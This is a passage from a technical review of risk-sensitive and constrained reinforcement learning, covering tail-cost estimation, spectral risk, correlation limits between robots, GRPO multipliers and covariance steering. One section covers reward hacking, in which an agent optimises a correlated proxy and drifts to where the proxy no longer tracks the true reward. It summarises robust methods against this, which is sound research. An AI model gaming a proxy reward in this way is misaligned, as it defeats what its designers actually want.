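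Tangri and Calliess explain such errors by how few episodes inform the estimate. They measure noise as the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value, for a fixed policy and $N$ episodes. Let $p$ be the violation probability, $\varepsilon$ the target, and $f$ the share of episodes with any cost at all. Under their assumptions, the noise is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{pN}\ \text{for the indicator},\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\ \text{for tail cost},\qquad \frac{1}{fN}\ \text{for the Cantelli limit}.$$

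With 1,000 episodes, a violation probability of 1% and a target of 2%, about 10 episodes contribute to the indicator and 20 to the tail cost. If every episode has some cost, all 1,000 contribute to the mean and variance. As the target becomes stricter, fewer episodes contribute to the indicator and tail cost, but all 1,000 still contribute to the mean and variance. In measurements on IcyLake, the noise for the indicator and tail cost grew as the target fell, while the noise for the Cantelli limit, which uses the mean and variance, stayed flat.

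The advantage depends on costs being frequent, meaning that $f$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ and preferably close to 1. Energy use meets this condition because a walking robot always uses some energy. Hazard costs meet it less well because, as a robot learns to avoid hazards, more of its episodes have no cost and fewer contribute to the estimate.

The analysis also assumes that costs do not vary too wildly among the informative episodes, which matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose that a policy costs 1,000 in one episode out of a thousand and 1 in every other episode. Every episode has a cost, so $f=1$. About 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no disaster, so their estimated variance is zero. A variance limit would not restrain this policy until a disaster occurred during training. Estimating variance from every episode is an improvement when bad episodes are extreme versions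 of ordinary ones, but it cannot detect a kind of episode that the agent has never seen.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two further problems with learning from the worst episodes. Its agents optimise the tail of the return without a safety limit, but the same problems arise when the tail cost is limited. The usual gradient estimate discards all but the worst fraction of episodes, so the agent learns nothing from its successes. It also weights each remaining episode by how far it lies beyond the estimated threshold of the tail, so every weight is zero if the worst episodes are equally bad. In a batch of 100 episodes from the example policy, the worst five all cost 100, so the estimated gradient of the tail cost is zero even though the tail cost is four times the budget.

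Luo and Delage add a second term to the objective, the average of the quantiles in the tail. This equals the tail average by definition, so the objective does not change. But quantiles satisfy a recursion similar to a Bellman equation, which lets the agent learn from all its episodes. In their experiments, this method performed considerably better than the usual gradient. It is an open question whether it would also help an agent keep a separate cost within a limit.

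### Assuming that costs are normal

Some algorithms estimate the tail from the mean and variance by assuming a normal distribution. WCSAC does this with a multiplier, and TRC, short for Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk, does it with a trust region. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, use the formula

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\approx\mu+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma ,$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ its quantile. Like Canary, these methods limit the mean of the episode total plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They differ in the multiple:

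| Tail fraction | Normal distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 3 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 7 |

Assuming normality makes a moderate difference when the tail fraction is large and a large difference when it is small. This is a drawback for limiting rare episodes, which requires a small tail fraction.

Like Canary, TRC needs the expected square of the episode cost, but it obtains this without a running cost. It pairs each step's cost with the expected cost after that step, whereas Canary pairs it with the cost before. If three steps are each certain to cost 1, they contribute 5, 3 and 1 to the square instead of 1, 3 and 5. This keeps the state smaller, but an agent that does not know the running cost cannot become more careful after a costly start.

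Kim and Oh trained three simulated robots to reach goals among hazards, with five runs per method. The cost rose smoothly as a robot approached and entered a hazard. They limited the tail cost of the worst 12.5% of episodes to 0.025 per step. TRC's reported tail values were 0.017, 0.016 and 0.019 violations per step. CPO, which limited the mean rather than the tail, had tail values between 0.041 and 0.058. WCSAC met the limit on one robot but exceeded it on the other two, with values of 0.067 and 0.167.

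These tail values are calculated from the normal formula rather than measured from the worst episodes, so the test assumes a normal distribution, as the method does. The resulting error is probably limited at this tail fraction. Recovering the standard deviations from the reported figures and applying the worst-case multiple instead of the normal one gives TRC tail values of about 0.024 to 0.028, at or slightly above the limit.

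They also transferred policies from simulation to a real wheeled robot without further training. In ten episodes per method, the robot hit an obstacle four times with CPO and never with TRC or WCSAC. The WCSAC policy had a return of −0.6, compared with 12.5 for TRC, so it avoided obstacles without doing the task. The lack of collisions is encouraging, but ten episodes are too few to estimate how often rare events happen. A policy that crashes in a quarter of its episodes would have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision.

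Tangri and Calliess left WCSAC out of their comparison because it learns from stored past experience, unlike the algorithms they included. Their figures for EcoAnt and PointGoal still show how far off an estimate that assumes a normal distribution can be at a target of 2%.

### Spectral risk

Tail cost gives the worst episodes equal weight and the others none. A *spectral risk measure* uses a smoother set of weights. It averages the quantiles of the episode cost,

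$$\int_0^1 F_C^{-1}(u)\,w(u)\,du ,$$

where the weights $w(u)$ are non-negative, never decrease as costs get worse, and have a total of 1. With $w(u)=1/\alpha$ for the worst fraction $\alpha$ and zero elsewhere, the result is the tail cost. With $w(u)=2u$ it is the expected cost of the worse of two random episodes, which earlier appeared as the mean plus the Gini deviation. For the example policy that is 19.

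*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) presents SRCPO, a method for such limits. Any spectral risk can be found by taking the expected value of a function of the episode cost, adding a constant, and minimizing the result over a family of functions. For a fixed function, SRCPO can improve the policy with policy gradients. A second part of the algorithm learns which functions lead to the best policy that satisfies the limits. This resembles the two-level method for variance, where one level searches for a target and the other for a policy.

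The method provably converges to an optimal policy when the numbers of states, actions and candidate functions are finite and the state includes the running cost. In the neural-network experiments, the policy received only the ordinary state, without the running cost, for a fair comparison with other algorithms, so the proof does not cover those results. SRCPO had the highest reward among the methods that stayed within their limits, on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and on walking robots with three constraints each.

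A distributional version of WCSAC earned more reward on the navigation tasks but exceeded the limits. According to the paper, this version estimates the tail cost from each state and then averages over states, which gives too low a value. Suppose the example policy has a cost of 0 in nine layouts out of ten and 100 in the tenth, with no other randomness. The starting layout then determines the cost, so the tail cost from each layout is either 0 or 100. Averaging these over layouts gives 10, which is the mean cost, while the true tail cost of the worst tenth of episodes is 100.

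### Risk at single steps

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply risk measures to single steps. They write their limits in terms of rewards. For the cost $c$ of a step, the *optimised certainty equivalent* is

$$\min_t\;\big\{t+\mathbb{E}[g(c-t)]\big\},$$

where $g$ determines how heavily costs above $t$ count and the expectation is over the steps that the policy visits. With $g(u)=\max(0,u)/\alpha$, this is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of steps. With $g(u)=u+\lambda u^2$, the same formula gives the mean plus $\lambda$ times the step variance, although this $g$ meets the usual conditions only over a limited range.

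For a fixed $t$, each step has a modified cost of $t+g(c-t)$, so the agent doesn't need to track a running cost, and a standard algorithm such as PPO can update the policy. Lee and colleagues also show that using a multiplier is then equivalent to imposing the limit, if some policy is strictly within the limit for every $t$ in a range around the best one. The algorithm still has to search for $t$.

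A single-step limit is convenient, but it ignores how costs are distributed across episodes. In the example, 1% of all steps cost 1, so the worst tenth of steps has an average cost of 0.1. This average would be the same if every episode had exactly ten costly steps instead of a tenth of the episodes having a hundred. When steps cost either 0 or 1 and the share of costly steps is below $\alpha$, this tail cost is the average cost per step divided by $\alpha$, so limiting it is the same as limiting expected cost with a different budget. A single-step limit is more informative when costs are graded, for example by the force of a collision, because it can then distinguish one violent impact from many light touches with the same total cost.

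## How can correlation and other statistics be limited?

Suppose a hospital has two robots that deliver medicine, and either one can cover for the other. Each robot fails in 10% of episodes. Patients are at risk only when both fail in the same episode, and how often that happens depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the failures.

| Correlation | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
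| 0 (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

To calculate the middle column, let $X$ be 1 if the first robot fails and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the second. With a failure probability of $p$ for each robot, the definition of correlation gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[XY]=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

Separate limits on each robot's expected cost can't distinguish these three cases, because $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ are 0.1 in every row. Such limits are common. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a multi-agent formulation in which the agents share a reward, but each has its own costs, which depend on the state and on that agent's action.

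### A cost for failing together

The simplest remedy is to add a third cost that equals 1 if both robots fail in the episode and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability that both fail. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) similarly writes the probability of a single failure as an expected cumulative cost. A budget of 0.02 for the third cost would rule out the last two rows of the table. Any algorithm for expected-cost constraints can enforce this budget, but the state must record whether each robot has already failed, because the robots may fail at different times.

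A covariance limit is closely related to this cost. If both means are fixed at 0.1, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}[XY]-0.01,$$

so limiting the covariance to 0.045 is the same as limiting joint failure to 5.5%. It also limits the correlation to 0.5, because both standard deviations are fixed at 0.3. But no designer would require a robot to fail in exactly 10% of episodes. If the means may fall, the limits come apart. Robots that fail in only 1% of episodes, but always together, have a correlation of 1 and a joint failure probability of 1%. A correlation limit of 0.5 would reject them, although patients would be safer than with the pair in the table's middle row.

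Correlation between failures can also help. If the two robots carry different medicines that a patient needs together, any failure spoils the episode, and correlated failures are better, as the last column of the table shows. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves more generally that positive dependence between failures helps when a single failure is enough to ruin a run, and hurts a redundant system that fails only if all its parts do.

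For redundant systems the effect can be large. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites measurements on three AI agents that triage cases, where the joint error rate was 3.53 times what it would be if the agents erred independently, at a correlation of 0.612. For two agents with equal error rates, those figures would imply that each errs about 19% of the time. At the same correlation, the hospital robots would fail together 6.5 times as often as independent ones, because a given correlation multiplies the chance of joint failure more when individual failures are rarer.

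A joint cost is harder to learn from than separate costs because it doesn't show which robot should have acted differently. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) addresses this for teams that share a constraint, such as robots carrying one load past an obstacle. The cost rises only when the team violates the constraint by more than it has so far in the episode. The algorithm divides each increase among the robots according to how strongly it depends on each robot's action at that moment. The paper reports 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe successes in the transport task as other constrained methods achieved. The calculation needs a differentiable model of how the robots move, which is easier to get in a simulator than in a real setting such as a hospital.

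Sometimes an agent learns to reduce correlation even though no constraint limits it. In a gridworld from *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), an agent can send several copies of itself across and choose which bridge each one takes. One random bridge is broken in each episode, and every copy on it is lost. The agent learned to spread its copies over at least two bridges.

### Turning a statistic into a weighted cost

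Many statistics have no fixed cost whose average equals them, but are functions of several averages. Covariance depends on $\mathbb{E}[XY]$, $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, and correlation also depends on $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. Write such a statistic as $g(m_1,\dots,m_k)$, where each $m_i=\mathbb{E}[f_i]$ is the average of some quantity $f_i$ that the agent can compute for each episode. By the chain rule,

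$$\nabla g=\sum_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial m_i}\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[f_i]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i f_i\Big],\qquad w_i=\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_i},$$

where the weights $w_i$ are held fixed at their current values while taking the second gradient. The statistic therefore has the same gradient as an ordinary expected cost, and the variance gradient is a special case. An algorithm can proceed as follows:

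1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate each $m_i$.
2. Calculate the weights from these estimates.
3. Take a small policy-gradient step, with $\sum_i w_if_i$ as the cost of each episode.
4. Discard the weights and start again with the new policy.

To enforce a limit, the algorithm multiplies this cost by a Lagrange multiplier, which it adjusts according to the statistic itself. The steps must be small because the weights are correct only near the policy that produced them.

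For covariance, the weighted cost is $XY-\mathbb{E}[Y]\,X-\mathbb{E}[X]\,Y$. In the hospital robot example, an episode costs 0.8 if both robots fail, −0.1 if exactly one fails and 0 if neither does. The negative cost slightly rewards the agent when only one robot fails, because separate failures lower the covariance. A covariance limit therefore needs expected-cost limits alongside it, for much the same reason that a variance limit does.

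A designer can't write down a fixed "correlation cost" because the weights have to change with the policy. *AETDICE* (2026) uses an example with two rewards to show the difference between scoring each episode and scoring the average rewards. Rewards that fit this example are (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) for three actions, with the logarithm of the product as the score. If the designer scores each episode and then averages the scores, the best policy always chooses (4, 4), for a score of $\log 16$. If the designer averages the rewards first and then scores the averages, it is better to choose between the other two actions with equal probability, which gives average rewards of (5, 5) and a score of $\log 25$. Correlation is like the second kind of score because it depends on the whole policy and can't be calculated one episode at a time.

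Estimating the weights from samples introduces bias, as it does for the variance gradient. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) proved that policy gradients can still find the global optimum when the objective is a concave function of several expected returns. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the bias with a corrected gradient estimate, so halving the error takes only about four times as many samples. Neither guarantee extends to correlation, because it is not concave.

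### The weighted cost for correlation

Let $u=(X-\mathbb{E}[X])/\sigma_X$ and $v=(Y-\mathbb{E}[Y])/\sigma_Y$ be the outcomes measured in standard deviations from their means. Applying the chain rule to the correlation gives the weighted cost

$$uv-\frac{\rho}{2}\,(u^2+v^2),$$

again with the means, the standard deviations and $\rho$ held fixed. The first term comes from the covariance and the second from the denominator. For the robots with a correlation of 0.5, an episode costs 4.5 if both fail, about −3.3 if one fails and about 0.06 if neither does.

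Under the correlation limit, the bonus for a single failure is three quarters as large as the penalty for a joint one, compared with an eighth under the covariance limit. The ratio is higher because correlation is covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. More single failures increase the standard deviations, which lowers the correlation even if joint failures are as frequent as before.

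The denominator also causes problems as the robots become safer. If each robot fails independently in 1% of episodes, an episode in which both fail has $uv\approx 99$. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this rises to about 999. Such episodes would be very rare, but when one occurred it would dominate the update. If a robot never fails in a batch, the estimated correlation is undefined.

One repair is to add a small constant to each variance, which makes the ratio shrink to zero when the outcomes stop varying. A cleaner option is to write the limit $\rho\le r$ without a fraction:

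$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)-r\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y\le 0 .$$

A policy that never fails satisfies this form of the constraint because both terms are zero. The constraint's gradient contains the ratio $\sigma_Y/\sigma_X$ and its inverse, which stay moderate if the two robots become safer at about the same rate.

Neither repair removes the sampling error. With $N$ episodes and a true correlation of zero, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.1 for 100 episodes. In the hospital example, suppose each robot fails in exactly ten of 100 episodes. The estimated correlation is −0.11 if the robots never fail in the same episode, 0 if they do so once, 0.11 if twice and 0.22 if three times. One more shared failure can therefore push the estimate over a limit of 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 10,000 episodes per estimate, and the policy would have to stay nearly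 constant while the agent collects them.

### Convex functions of visitation frequencies

Stronger guarantees exist when the limit defines a convex set of visitation frequencies. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) lets the designer define several measurements per step, such as whether the agent hits a rock or is in a particular place, and requires their expected discounted totals to lie in a convex set. A box-shaped set reproduces ordinary expected-cost limits, but the set could also be a ball, which keeps the expected totals near a target.

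Their algorithm, APPROPO, treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round it chooses a weight for every measurement, shifting weight towards the directions in which recent policies lay outside the set. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then find a policy that does well on the weighted sum. The result is a *mixed policy*, which picks one of the trained policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end.

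If the problem has a solution and each training step is exact, the mixed policy's distance from a set with a suitable shape, a convex cone, is at most

$$\frac{B}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}$$

after $T$ rounds, where $B$ is the largest possible size of a measurement vector. (Other bounded convex sets need an extra coordinate and a slightly weaker bound.) With $B=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a million rounds would guarantee a distance of 0.1, and every round contains a whole reinforcement learning problem. In practice APPROPO stores earlier policies and reuses them when it can, so it needs far less training than this bound suggests.

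Miryoosefi and colleagues tested APPROPO on a small grid where a simulated Mars rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, and 5% of its actions are random. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the reward at least −0.17. Over 25 runs, APPROPO satisfied the safety limit and reached about the same reward as the multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues, in a similar number of steps (about 8,000). They then added a diversity limit, which required the rover's visitation frequencies to be within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 of an even spread over the upper-right half of the grid. This raised the number of measurements from 2 to 66. APPROPO also met the new limit, which the multiplier method cannot express.

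A mixed policy is awkward to deploy in a safety task because it may satisfy the limit only on average. For example, if half of its policies never hit a rock and the other half hit one 40% of the time, the average is 20%, which the limit permits.

Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, train individual policies instead. They apply the chain rule to a function $f$ of the visitation frequencies $q$, so that the reward for each state-action pair becomes

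$$r(s,a)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial q(s,a)} .$$

For entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its visits, this reward is $-\log q(s,a)-1$. The reward is about −0.9 for a state-action pair that takes up 90% of the agent's time and about 1.3 for one that takes up 10%, which encourages the agent to visit pairs it has rarely visited.

Milosevic and Scherf argue that trust-region methods such as PPO lose little when $f$ is nonlinear. These methods already make small local improvements, because even ordinary expected return is non-convex in a neural network's parameters. Q-learning doesn't carry over directly, since it relies on a Bellman equation with a fixed reward. They also propose scaling each update by how much it changes the visitation frequencies. They tested this on a 5 × 5 grid, where two policies had to behave as differently as possible while staying within 0.1 bits of a starting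 policy. The scaled updates came close to the best solution and converged better than plain policy gradients with a multiplier. The other experiment had only two states and two actions, so there is no evidence yet that the scaling helps large networks.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, train an agent to maximise entropy under a convex limit, which may be on an expected cost or on the KL divergence from an expert's visitation frequencies. They penalise the square of any excess over the limit, as in the early variance method of Tamar and colleagues. They prove that the last policy comes close to the optimum and to meeting the limit, provided that the numbers of states and actions are finite and the policy class is suitable. Older guarantees concerned the average over all policies during training, where an overly cautious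 policy could cancel out a dangerous one.

### Statistics that fall outside these methods

Visitation frequencies don't show which events happened in the same episode. Suppose the first hospital robot works in the morning, the second works in the afternoon, and each fails on 10% of days. The visitation frequencies are the same whether the robots fail on the same days or on different ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore separates objectives that depend on visitation frequencies from those that depend on the probabilities of whole trajectories. If the afternoon state also records whether the morning robot failed, the probability of joint failure can be calculated from visitation frequencies.

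Memory is not enough if the resulting set is not convex. Suppose each of two robots fails independently in 20% of episodes under one policy and never fails under another. The covariance between their failures is zero under both policies. A mixed policy that uses each half the time has a failure rate of 10% per robot and a joint failure rate of 2%, so the correlation is 0.11. The failures are correlated because a single coin toss chooses the policy for both robots, which makes them more likely to fail in the same episodes. APPROPO's mixed policies could therefore create the correlation that a designer wanted to avoid.

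| Quantity to limit | State needs a record of the episode | Allowed set is convex |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | No | Yes |
| Distance of visitation frequencies from a target | No | Yes |
| Both robots fail at the same step | No | Yes |
| Both robots fail in the same episode | Yes | Yes |
| Violation probability | Yes | Yes |
| Tail cost | Yes | No |
| Covariance or correlation of episode outcomes | Yes | No |

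The table lists tail cost in its non-convex part for a similar reason. If one policy always has a cost of 25, and another has a cost of 250 in 1% of episodes and zero in the rest, each averages 25 over its worst 10% of episodes. An even mixture of the two averages 36.25 over its worst 10%.

### How covariance distorts the multipliers in GRPO

Covariance can also interfere with ordinary expected-cost limits. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for fine-tuning language models. It generates a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's mean, so it doesn't need a critic.

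Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add multipliers to GRPO. The obvious way is to combine the reward and the cost first, as $S=\lambda_RR-\lambda_CC$, and then standardise $S$ within the group. But the standard deviation of $S$ depends on how the two vary together:

$$\sigma_S^2=\lambda_R^2\sigma_R^2+\lambda_C^2\sigma_C^2-2\lambda_R\lambda_C\operatorname{Cov}(R,C).$$

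They show that the standardised cost then has an effective multiplier of $\lambda_C\sigma_C/\sigma_S$ instead of $\lambda_C$. Suppose both multipliers and both standard deviations are 0.5.

| Correlation of reward and cost | $\sigma_S$ | Effective multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.58 |

A prompt whose risky answers are also the rewarding ones therefore has three times the influence of a prompt whose risky answers are not, although the multipliers are the same.

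Girgis and colleagues also claim that changing one multiplier changes the relative weights of the other terms. This is too strong for a single group, because the denominator is one number that rescales the entire update and leaves the ratios between the multipliers unchanged. The covariance can change the direction of an update only when the algorithm averages over groups with different denominators, which it normally does. Separately, terms with a large standard deviation have more influence than their multipliers alone would give them, whatever the covariance.

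Their solution is to standardise the reward and each cost separately and combine them afterwards:

$$A=\lambda_R\,\frac{R-\bar R}{\sigma_R}-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\frac{C_k-\bar C_k}{\sigma_{C_k}} .$$

Each standardised term now has exactly its own multiplier, but they acknowledge that the algorithm no longer optimises the original Lagrangian. Standardisation also gives rare violations more weight. In a group of eight answers, a lone violation is 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, while each of four violations is only one standard deviation above it.

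The first test compared the two versions on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal with at most 1% of lava or low-battery violations. When the algorithm combined the signals before standardising them, it pushed both violation rates almost to zero early in training and left the violation budget unused. When it standardised each signal separately, the rates rose towards the limit and results varied less across five seeds. The other tests used a vision-language model on a driving benchmark and language models of three sizes on school mathematics problems.

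| Test | Measure | Combined first | Standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Overall score | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving | Stays on the drivable area | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Driving | Progress along the route | 0.868 | 0.796 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct answers | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters | Correct answers | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Correct answers | 73.1% | 88.7% |

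The mathematics test rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint. The largest model averaged 120 tokens per answer when the algorithm combined the signals before standardising them, and 257 when it standardised them first, so combining them first had made answers shorter but less often correct. Separate standardisation did better on the constraints throughout the table but did not meet them all. In the driving test, 95.7% of scenes were free of at-fault collisions, below the target of 99%. PPO with a multiplier reached 98.6% and also matched the new method on mathematics with the largest model, though PPO has to train a critic.

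*CorrGRPO* (2026) does the opposite and deliberately includes correlation in the denominator. In one of its examples, a program earns one reward for running without errors and another for passing all tests. Since a program that passes must also run, the second reward partly repeats the first. If 90% of programs run, the correlation between the rewards rises from 0.25 to 0.36 as the pass rate rises from 36% to 54%. *CorrGRPO* increases the denominator as the correlation grows, which weakens the combined signal and avoids counting the same success twice. This adjusts the size of updates but doesn't limit the correlation.

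### Correlation as an assumption

Work on *reward hacking* also uses correlation, but as an assumption about the true reward and a proxy for it. Designers often train an agent on a proxy because they can't measure the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r$ over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. If a proxy learned from data has a mean squared error of at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$.

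Nothing forces this correlation to persist once the agent behaves differently from the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore train the agent for the worst true reward that the correlation permits. If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, a new policy improves the true reward by at least

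$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visitation frequencies are from the reference policy's.

Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among four actions, with proxy rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and $r=0.6$. A policy that splits its choices evenly between the two actions with proxy reward 1 has $\chi^2=1$, so the guaranteed improvement in true reward is 0.6. A policy that always takes the first action has the same proxy reward but $\chi^2=3$, and its true reward could be 0.53 lower than the reference policy's. The correlation guarantees that the first two actions are good on average, but one of them may still be bad.

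In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than policies from an earlier method that only penalises distance from the reference policy. This is partly expected, because they were trained for the worst case. The bound also does not cover actions that the reference policy never takes, where the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

With an imposed limit, the agent would measure a correlation under its own current policy and change its behaviour until the correlation was acceptable. Direct limits of this kind on the outcomes of behaviour are very rare, if they exist at all. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026) penalises correlations outside a permitted range, but the agent selects the correlation between two assets directly, as its action. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an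 agent for making the states and actions within a trajectory predictable from one another, but sets no threshold. A designer who wanted to cap the correlation between two robots' failures could combine the weighted cost above with a multiplier, but would have little experimental evidence on whether training remains stable.

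## When can a distance limit and a statistical limit replace each other?

A robot that passes 1 cm from a person in every episode is unsafe, but its distance has zero variance, so it satisfies any limit on the variance of distance. Another robot stays 5 metres away in half of its episodes and 20 metres away in the other half. It never endangers anyone, but its distance has a variance of 56.25 m², so a variance limit might reject it. A minimum distance of 1 metre would reject the first robot and accept the second.

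A distance limit also has gaps, because it does not constrain correlation or variance. Two hospital robots that always keep 1 metre away from people meet the limit even if, on one day in ten, both batteries run flat and no medicine arrives. The limit would also permit a robot to use ten times as much energy on some days as on others.

In some cases one limit implies the other. If a robot must stay between 5 and 20 metres from a person, the variance of its distance can be at most $(20-5)^2/4=56.25$, because the distance varies most when the robot spends half the time at each end. A minimum distance without a maximum does not limit the variance. To enforce a distance limit, a variance limit must be combined with a limit on the mean, as it must for costs, and even then it usually guarantees the distance only with some probability.

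### Steering the mean and spread of a position

*Covariance steering*, a branch of control theory, combines the two kinds of limit in this way. A position has several coordinates, so a covariance matrix describes its spread, giving the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. In *Covariance Control of Discrete-Time Gaussian Linear Systems Using Affine Disturbance Feedback Control*, Balci and Bakolas (2021) look for the controls that bring a system to a required mean at a fixed time with the least expected effort. The covariance at that time must be no larger than a target in any direction.

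The state $x$ changes linearly from step to step, with control $u$ and random noise $w$. A common type of controller adds a planned control $v$ to a correction for the deviation from the mean $\mu$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad u_t=v_t+K_t(x_t-\mu_t).$$

If the noise has mean zero and covariance $W$, the mean and the covariance $\Sigma$ then follow separate equations:

$$\mu_{t+1}=A\mu_t+Bv_t,\qquad \Sigma_{t+1}=(A+BK_t)\,\Sigma_t\,(A+BK_t)^{\mathsf T}+W .$$

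The planned control moves the mean, and the correction separately changes the spread. Suppose a robot's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 m. If the robot corrects 60% of its deviation, 40% remains, so the new variance is $0.4^2\times 0.4^2+0.12^2=0.04$ and the standard deviation falls to 0.2 m. No correction can bring it below 0.12 m, because the noise is added after the robot acts.

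The mean and covariance are separate here, unlike in the earlier cost examples, so Balci and Bakolas can turn the whole problem into a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem whose constraints may apply to entire matrices.

To turn a required clearance into a condition on the mean and covariance, Kumagai and Oguri (2026), in *On the Optimality of Markovian Policies for Chance-Constrained Covariance Steering*, use a standard property of normal distributions. If the distance $D$ from a flat wall has mean $\mu_D$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$, then

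$$\mathbb{P}(D\ge m)\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mu_D\ge m+\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_D .$$

A collision occurs when $D$ falls below zero, so $m=0$. If the errors are normal and the collision probability may be at most 1%, the multiple $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the mean clearance must be at least 0.47 m. If the errors could have any distribution, Cantelli's inequality gives a multiple of $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95, and the mean clearance must be at least 1.99 m. To stay a full metre from the wall with 99% probability, the robot would need a mean clearance of 1.47 m for normal errors or 2.99 m for any distribution.

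These figures apply to one step. If the errors were independent, a robot with a 1% risk at each of 20 steps would hit the wall in about 18% of runs. Kumagai and Oguri therefore use a much stricter target in one test with 20 steps and two straight boundaries. They allow a 0.05% probability of crossing each boundary at each step, so the risk over the whole run is at most 2% (40 × 0.05%). At 0.05%, a standard deviation of 0.2 m would require a mean clearance of 0.66 m under the normal assumption and 8.94 m without it.

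### What covariance steering assumes

Balci and Bakolas assume that the designer knows the matrices $A$ and $B$, that the noise is normal, and that the controller sees the exact state. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Kumagai and Oguri allow noisy measurements, so the position's covariance is the sum of the covariances of the estimated position and the estimation error. The controller can reduce only the first, so a poor sensor raises the required clearance no matter how well the robot steers.

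Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2023), in *Data-Driven Covariance Steering Control Design*, design the controller from recorded controls and states, so the designer does not need to know $A$ and $B$. The system must still be linear, and only its starting state is random. They leave noise during the motion to future work. On a simple system with a position and a velocity, 15 steps of noise-free data gave nearly the same controller as full knowledge of the matrices. The paper also cites extensions to nonlinear systems and non-normal distributions.

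The controller in these methods is *affine*: its output is a constant plus a linear function of what it observes. Kumagai and Oguri prove that the best affine controller that uses all past states can be replaced by one that uses only the current state and takes the same actions. For 20 steps, this reduces the number of correction matrices from 210 to 20. An agent with a variance limit on its total cost needs to remember the costs so far, but a limit on position at each step doesn't require this memory because the current state includes the position. They add that nobody knows whether affine controllers are the best of all controllers under such constraints.

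A neural network that steers a robot around people is not affine, and the distribution of the robot's positions can be far from normal. Suppose a robot passes a person 1 metre to the left in half of its runs and 1 metre to the right in the rest. Its clearance is always 1 metre, but its average sideways position is where the person stands, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put the robot within 10 cm of the person's position in 8% of runs. The designer of such a robot would have to limit the mean and variance of its clearance instead of its position.

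### Limiting the worst step

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) does not need a model of the dynamics. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the expected cost of the worst step in an episode. A maximum is not a sum over steps, so at first sight the usual methods for expected costs do not apply. SCPO solves this by adding the highest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state and charging the agent only when a step exceeds it:

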